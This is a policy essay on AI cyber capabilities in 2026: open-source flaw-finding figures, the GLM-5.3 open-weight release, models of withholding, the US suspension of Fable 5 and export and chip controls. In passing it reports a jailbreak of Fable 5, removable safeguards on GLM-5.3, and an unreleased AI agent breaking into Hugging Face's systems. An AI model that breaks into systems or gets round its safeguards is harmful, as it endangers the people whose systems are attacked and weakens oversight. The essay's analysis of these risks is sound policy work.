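By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

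Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published figures for each stage of the work:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, nearly all at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
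| Patched | 75 |

The model was right often enough to be useful. About 62% of the flaws that people checked were real and serious, and if the same is true of the rest, it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. But maintainers had patched only 14% of those reported to them. (The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive reports immediately.)

Anthropic had good reasons to expect more patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and they were still early in that period. Some may also have fixed flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic admitted that it was adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

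Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this backlog, which held about six in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. So finding flaws, which AI had made easy, was no longer what defenders most needed help with.

A patch protects only those who install it, as the NHS learned from WannaCry. Anthropic did not count installations. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to a browser. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device still has to receive the new version.

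Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. These flaws may have been less serious than those in the table, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, it seems a weaker model can be very useful to an organisation with the staff and authority to change its own software.

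### How close GLM-5.3 came

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms among those that tested it with Z.ai. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old.

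Z.ai then released the weights. The defenders in Project Glasswing had had access to Mythos Preview for less than five months before anyone with enough computers could download and run a similar model. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai's took less than three.

Tests of GLM-5.3 gave very different impressions of how far it had caught up:

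| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Building exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Exploiting well-defended software | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Completing a multi-stage attack | Irregular, a security firm | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, in a different set) |

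Anthropic's result, reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), is the closest comparison with the model Anthropic had restricted. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could be chance. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that attackers now had access to models similar to Mythos Preview, but accepted that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders.

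Z.ai's own scores, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, show a larger gap on well-defended software. They also show rapid improvement, since the previous model, GLM-5.2, scored only 24.4% on that test. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended. If the two skills grow together, developers may struggle to give the public one without the other. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to build exploits had more than doubled, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

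GLM-5.3 could score 54.4% without fully breaking into more than half of the programs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests, but when the US and British AI institutes tested it in July, it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 did better than any open model the firm had tested but was far behind newer closed models at long attacks. CAISI put GLM-5.3's lag behind leading American models at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates a somewhat longer lag. The tests suggest that GLM-5.3 roughly matched April's Mythos Preview,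 but that the best closed models had improved since then. Defenders with the newest models still had an advantage over attackers who relied on GLM-5.3.

Anthropic and Irregular both found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once they had the weights.

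### Attacks and defence since the release

By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point and, Blanco reports, thinks it weakens the case for banning open models.

It is good evidence against an immediate wave of disasters, but much weaker evidence against smaller or later attacks, because a month is a short time and an attacker's private copy leaves no records with a provider. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using its models partly because those models ran on its computers. If an attacker ran GLM-5.3 privately, the victim might never learn which model, if any, had helped.

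Attackers were already using AI before this release. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercriminals are not held back by any single task, and that they could gain more from a private assistant that speeds up all their work than from a model that excels at building exploits. If Saxe is right, tests of exploit-building miss much of what open models offer criminals, and much of the change had already come with GLM-5.2.

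The best-documented defensive use also involved GLM-5.2. In July an AI agent broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face's computer systems. The agent turned out to be an unreleased model that OpenAI had been testing with reduced safeguards. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

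In this case, open weights let a defender act when hosted models refused to help. But this is only one case, and nobody has compared the models on the same evidence under controlled conditions. Hugging Face also had expertise and equipment that a small hospital lacks. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and needs about ten accelerators. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models refuse, but it did not want providers to abandon their safeguards.

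Z.ai has tried to help smaller defenders directly. It released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes, and invited open-source maintainers to have their projects scanned. But its published totals, like Anthropic's figure of 10,000, count flaws found, so they don't show how much safer anyone became.

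Defenders had other substitutes too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By late June, researchers could find many of the same flaws without Mythos, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security firm Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests, though Aisle was promoting a product.

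### Whom withholding delays

Restricting a model delays only those who have no substitute, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or one they develop themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically, comparing sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, with ordinary defenders, such as small security teams.

Each group has a constant chance of obtaining a substitute at any moment. In Commey's illustration, adversaries do so at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. With a rate of *r*, the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Immediate release gives everybody the capability, but it adds something only for those who would otherwise still lack it. If 1 stands for the full capability, the expected gains after one year are:

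| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year without release | What release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | e^(−0.95) = 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | e^(−0.70) = 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost 0 | Almost 0% | Nearly 1 |

Ordinary defenders gain more from a model's release than sophisticated adversaries do, because more of them would otherwise have gone without one. This supports the claim that withholding a model can protect the powerful from the weak. But opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full benefit of the model, because they would not go to the trouble of finding a substitute.

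Suppose a given amount of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in those of sophisticated adversaries. Release then has a net benefit of 0.11 before counting opportunists. If the same amount of capability does even 12% as much harm in opportunists' hands, that harm cancels the benefit. This calculation omits privacy, competition and the other advantages of open models, as well as the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. Still, it shows why considering only states and other capable adversaries isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

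The comparison between defenders and adversaries also depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey's main calculation assumes that the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). After a year, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, but after six months it adds slightly more for adversaries, 0.68 against 0.67. If the model is equally useful to both and defenders instead find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries, release after a year adds 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.

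### When a private window helps

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a period of private access. For this to provide a real head start, they must put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model, or an equivalent, becomes public. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *t* the length of the window in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

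*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the adversary if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either of them finishes before the window closes. For a defender who takes six months on average, *m* is 2. With *s* at 0.95 and a window of half a year, the result is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 0.52.

Here is the same calculation for faster and slower defenders:

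| Average time to deploy protection | Half-year window | Window that never closes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 81% |
| 6 months | 52% | 68% |
| 1 year | 32% | 51% |
| 2 years | 18% | 34% |

A defender who normally takes a year to repair flaws gains about as much from halving that time as from unlimited early access. Faster repair also does not disadvantage people outside the programme, whereas a longer early-access period makes them wait longer. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a public-private clearinghouse that checks AI-discovered flaws, ranks them by urgency and sends them to defenders in government and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

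If GLM-5.3's release marks the end of defenders' early-access window, the window for Mythos Preview lasted about 4.7 months. A defender who takes six months on average would have had a 46% chance of finishing in that time, compared with only 7% during Z.ai's two-week delay. Z.ai wanted the delay mainly to test its safeguards, so the 7% figure is not a fair measure of whether it served its purpose. However, maintainers took about two weeks to patch one serious flaw.

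Commey chose these rates to illustrate the argument and didn't base them on measurements. The paper lists what researchers would need to find out, including how long each group takes to get a substitute and how many attackers act only because an AI model is public. Commey's model also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, whereas GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in one test and well behind newer models in others. It doesn't account for selected partners leaking the capability or patches failing.

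The assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently fits 2026 worst. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 gave both groups a substitute on the same day. After that, restricting a model like Mythos Preview could delay only people who lacked the equipment or skill to run GLM-5.3, and many of them were probably ordinary defenders. Commey considers a similar case, in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Keeping another model closed then doesn't weaken that state, so the restriction can be justified only by preventing misuse by others or rare but severe losses.

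Commey used the model to compare four policies: permanent control, a private window followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. With the main assumptions, the private window came first and open weights with safeguards a close second. But across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each policy sometimes won:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
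|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Private window, then release | 31.3% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on which assumptions Commey allowed, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Permanent control was the best policy in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider. It did best when opportunistic misuse was common and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes. Safeguards that experts can remove were often still worthwhile, because they deterred casual attackers. The results therefore don't favor a single policy, but a developer can use the model to decide what to measure before claiming that secrecy gives defenders more time.

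### Who chose the defenders

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. Its first partners built or maintained software on which much of the internet depends. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with the existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Every member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

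These criteria were sensible for a small programme, because repairing widely used software protects even people who have never heard of it, and each additional member adds another place where the model might leak. But Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and the programme's roughly 200 members are at most one in a thousand of them. Anthropic said it was working to release the capability more widely, but that it lacked safeguards strong enough to do so safely and knew of no other developer that had them. In the meantime, it planned to expand a separate programme that lets verified security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions.

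Z.ai argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies. It also chose its early testers, but their privileged access lasted only two weeks. After that, a small team could run GLM-5.3 itself if it had the hardware, or subscribe to Z.ai's hosted version from $18 a month. The hosted version is much cheaper, but a team that uses it to scan private code reveals that code, and perhaps its unfixed flaws, to Z.ai.

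Both companies alone decided who would get early access and when it would end. The people who depended on the software had no say, although some of them could still benefit. A hospital outside Project Glasswing would be safer if a partner fixed a flaw in an operating system the hospital used and hospital staff installed the update. But none of the 200 members had any reason to look for flaws in a booking system custom-built for the hospital.

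## US export controls on AI models and chips

Anthropic and Z.ai chose their own early users, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that officials knew of the plan and had not objected. Two days after the release, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, showed officials how it had jailbroken the model.

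At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those it employed (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its first error at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8.

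### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this letter the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

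Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but its order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither the rule nor the law establishes that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

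Export law covers some transfers inside the United States. If a company in California gives an Indian engineer a controlled radar design, the law treats this as an export to India, even if the engineer never leaves California. But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

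Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review answers that an engineer can, with enough work, also reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on transfers to foreigners in the United States exempts that version. A better theory for the government, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build a hacking tool. This would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.

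A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide, as happened in Bernstein's encryption case after the government backed down.

### The security case

The government's worry was real even if its legal theory was imperfect. A separate Just Security analysis of model outputs notes that a foreign adversary can benefit from a hosted model without obtaining its weights, for example by having it write code for missile guidance. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already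 used the technique.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a quick, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can judge the technical merits afterwards. Unlike customers' loss of a model for three weeks, a break-in at a power company can't be undone. Amazon's warning also deserves some weight because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly.

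Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had found a few minor flaws that were already known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic thought that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if hacking ability was the only concern. The Pentagon had been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary celebrated the order.

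The order was also a poor fit for the threat. It did not apply to American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. On 16 June, four days into the suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, foreigners now had a permanent substitute for the capabilities the jailbreak had exposed. If Sacks was right, the substitute was much weaker, because GLM-5.2 turned known browser flaws into working attacks far less often than Mythos Preview did.

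Government pressure led Anthropic to fix the problem. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested it before the Commerce Department lifted the controls, the Miami Herald reported. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government partners access to models before release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's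 Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. These commitments gave the government influence over Anthropic's future models.

Foreign users had no part in this agreement, though it affects them. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it must now tell the US government about activity it considers malicious. During the suspension, a small group of American cybersecurity firms were the first outside users to regain access to Mythos 5, while foreign security teams had to wait. CEPA, a Washington research group, argues that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

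### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to take a lighter approach. Under it, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The executive order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

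Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner explains the reasoning at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. A licensing authority sets standards for a product and decides who gets it early and when the public gets it. Conner argues that the administration now does all of this for the most powerful models, without a law from Congress, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

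His main example is OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company gave it only to a small group of partners, and said it had done so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced Fable's return, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. The critics come from more than one political side. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June scheme "de facto involuntary licensing", and its author had made the same argument when Trump signed the order.

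Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating who could have early access to new AI models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

Developers can still legally decline to take part in the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a possible weakness, since the government might never see a dangerous model if its developer declined. However, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives said bypassing the review would be risky. "Licensing" therefore fairly describes how the largest companies behave, though it overstates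 what the law requires.

The informal system is worse than a licensing law in one respect, because such a law would normally give companies published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The administration completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials were still withholding details. Conner's unanswered questions include which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The judges who ruled for Bernstein in 1999 objected that encryption exporters had no firm deadline and no access to a court, and outsiders cannot check whether the AI framework has the same faults.

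Conner gives an example of how officials could abuse this secrecy. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, give it the newest models and deny them to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but voters might not find out if it did.

Even so, Conner, a sharp critic of the administration, accepts that the order to Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Both accept that the government should have some power to restrict models, but object to how officials used it.

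The framework could also help defenders whom Project Glasswing left out. Trump's order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. Cryptographers made the same objection to key escrow.

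### Why open weights are harder to restrict

The United States had already tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and certain closed weights. The rule exempted published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises it for leaving most open AI development uncontrolled. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. This removed the export category that would have covered weights, which helps explain why Commerce had to rely on a private letter a year later.

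The 2026 framework has a similar gap. Ramkumar reports that it exempts open models made by American companies, whatever their hacking ability. The practical reason for treating published weights differently is that nobody can withdraw them. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in an evening, which would have been impossible with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

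However, the fact that an open model cannot be recalled is also a reason to examine it more carefully before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues against exempting open models from the duty to reduce risks. This position is reasonable for American developers, but an American review would not bind Z.ai.

In July some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. A listing would not by itself stop Americans from downloading models those companies had published. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*,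 OpenAI and Google signed a letter Nvidia organised against limits on open weights only after their absence had drawn attention, and Anthropic did not sign.

What would a ban involve? Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, a November article for Lawfare, ask whether a government could implement one at all and what it would mean for countries that want control of their own technology. There are several places where officials could try to enforce it:

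| Whom the ban restricts | What officials could do | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Require a licence before they publish weights | Use a foreign model |
| American hosts and download sites | Forbid them to offer listed models | Use a foreign host, or copy the file from someone |
| People who already have a copy | Search private computers | Keep quiet about it |

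The second option is probably the most effective, because most people who use a large open model rent it from a host. But this means the ban would mainly affect ordinary users, while a criminal gang with its own accelerators would keep its copy. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption had the same flaw. The best security argument for a ban is that it might still deter casual attackers who would not look for another source.

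A Just Security article argues that a blanket ban on exporting American open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted one, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. Another article there predicts that other countries would build on Chinese models instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't work and focusing instead on the firms that provide access to models. That could catch many abuses, but not those by attackers who run private copies, because they don't need a provider.

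A ban would also revive the constitutional dispute over whether code is speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but says that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. The argument looks weaker for weights than it was for encryption. The judges in *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to communicate, and people don't read a model's billions of weights to learn another engineer's ideas.

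### Chips

On the day Commerce lifted its order, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison fits chips better than models. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture and ship, so officials can license their sale and inspectors can count them, which wasn't possible with encryption.

Chips also can't be copied the way leaked model weights can, so smugglers have to bring in every accelerator they supply. This matters much more for training models than for running them. Suppose a developer needs 20,000 accelerators for three months to train a model. With 1,000 smuggled ones, the same work would take at least 60 months. Running a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes only about ten accelerators. Chip controls can therefore slow the arrival of new models, but they do little to stop a determined group from using an existing one.

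For years Chinese companies could avoid the controls without smuggling, by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the rule controls the chips, Commerce does not have to argue that renting out a computer is itself an export, which was the weak point of its order to Anthropic.

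Smuggling is harder to measure. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* mentioned that the rule's replacement might include controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had followed the rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. His admission is persuasive because it was awkward for Nvidia, but it does not show how many chips were smuggled.

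Some evidence suggests that the controls matter to Chinese developers anyway. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is a forecast about one company, which might still find other chips. If the forecast is right, and the length of task that closed models can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, that length would grow by a further factor of about 2.1 in the extra six months before each new Moonshot release, extending the closed models' lead.

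Defenders could use that time. Under Commey's illustrative rates, a defender who typically needs six months would have a 64% chance of finishing in time with a one-year head start, compared with 52% with a six-month head start. Other Chinese companies might release a model sooner. Still, the security argument for chip controls is stronger than the one for the June order, because chip controls can delay an irreversible release without taking a model away from anyone who already uses it.

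Activists, small firms and foreign universities that use Chinese open models would also wait longer for better ones, though they have no part in the rivalry between the United States and China. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

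### Who gained

The executive branch gained the most. It showed that it could remove a hosted model worldwide with one letter, and it won influence over early access without asking Congress for new powers. In the 1990s, officials could delay a company's foreign sales, but they could not disable encryption that customers already had.

The effect on large AI companies is mixed. Anthropic lost its newest products for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI waited at least 12 days before its broad launch. Both also gave up some control over their early users. Licensing often protects established firms from newcomers who cannot afford to comply, but this framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Ramkumar reports that Meta and SpaceX might not be covered, and Nvidia's open models are exempt.

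Foreign governments gained a strong argument for building their own AI, but few have the chips or money to do it soon. Relying on Chinese weights instead is also risky. Webster points out that a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing security as much as development, so China could also close its next model to a government seeking independence from Washington.

The public gained a stronger filter on Fable 5 and perhaps some time to repair software, but little power to decide together. An elected government has a better claim than Anthropic to choose who may use a dangerous model, but voters can't judge its choices while it keeps the rules secret. Several senators have asked the administration to explain the framework, and members of Congress have introduced bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would begin to set rules for restricting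 AI models.

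## Whether individual access adds up to collective power

AI can make a person much more capable and still leave them weaker relative to a large organisation. Suppose capability is the number of people plus *k* times their computing power, where *k* is how much useful work AI gets from each unit. An individual has one unit, a firm of 1,000 people has 1,000,000 units, and both use the same AI model.

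| *k* | Individual | Firm | Firm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 2,000 | about 2,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 11,000 | about 10,900 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1,001,000 | about 500,000 times |

The last column also shows how many individuals would have to pool their efforts to match the firm. Without AI, it would take a thousand people. With *k* at 1, it would take half a million, even though AI has doubled what each person can do, and half a million people are much harder to organise.

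The gap grows because the firm's lead in computing is larger than its lead in staff, and better AI makes computing count for more. If the firm had only 1,000 units of computing, its advantage would stay at 1,000 whatever the value of *k*. So giving everyone the same model doesn't give them equal power unless they can also afford to run it as much as each other.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published by the AI research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how access to AI became less equal. For a while, rich and poor people could get the same quality of AI assistance for about a dollar a day. Then developers found that models gave better answers if they did more computing on each question, and OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that did the most. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that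 she expects rich people to turn money into AI labour more efficiently than others can. A billionaire who hires people has to find the right skills and manage them, whereas AI workers can be copied.

### How much extra computing helps

The table assumes that a million units of computing do a million times as much as one. This is roughly right for work that splits into separate jobs, such as writing a million letters, but on a single hard problem each extra unit usually helps less than the last. If the benefit grew only with the square root of computing, then with *k* at 1 the individual would have 2 and the firm 2,000, so the firm would still have 1,000 times as much as the individual.

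AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that tests with a fixed limit on computing power understate what AI agents can do. According to The Decoder, success rates rose by up to 25% when the institute raised the limit, and newer models gained the most.

James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026), cites Ord's analysis of the institute's data, which found that Claude Opus 4.5 had to produce 370 times as much written reasoning to improve as much as a person does by thinking for ten times as long. Opus 4.6 needed 46 times as much. If those rates held at every scale, the firm's million units in the toy model would be worth about 220 with Opus 4.5 and about 4,100 with Opus 4.6. Its advantage would fall from 1,000 to about 610 with Opus 4.5 but rise to about 2,500 with Opus 4.6.

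Ord's data set is very small, its error bars are large and nobody has tested a millionfold increase, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that equal access can narrow a gap with one model and widen it with the next.

### When a little capability is enough

Relative power matters most in contests that the stronger side wins, such as advertising, lobbying or an expensive lawsuit. Other tasks require a fixed level of capability. Suppose it takes a capability of 1.5 to understand a set of public contracts well enough to expose a fraud. In the toy model, an individual can't do this without AI but can once *k* reaches 0.5. Because the contracts are already public, the firm's computers make no difference.

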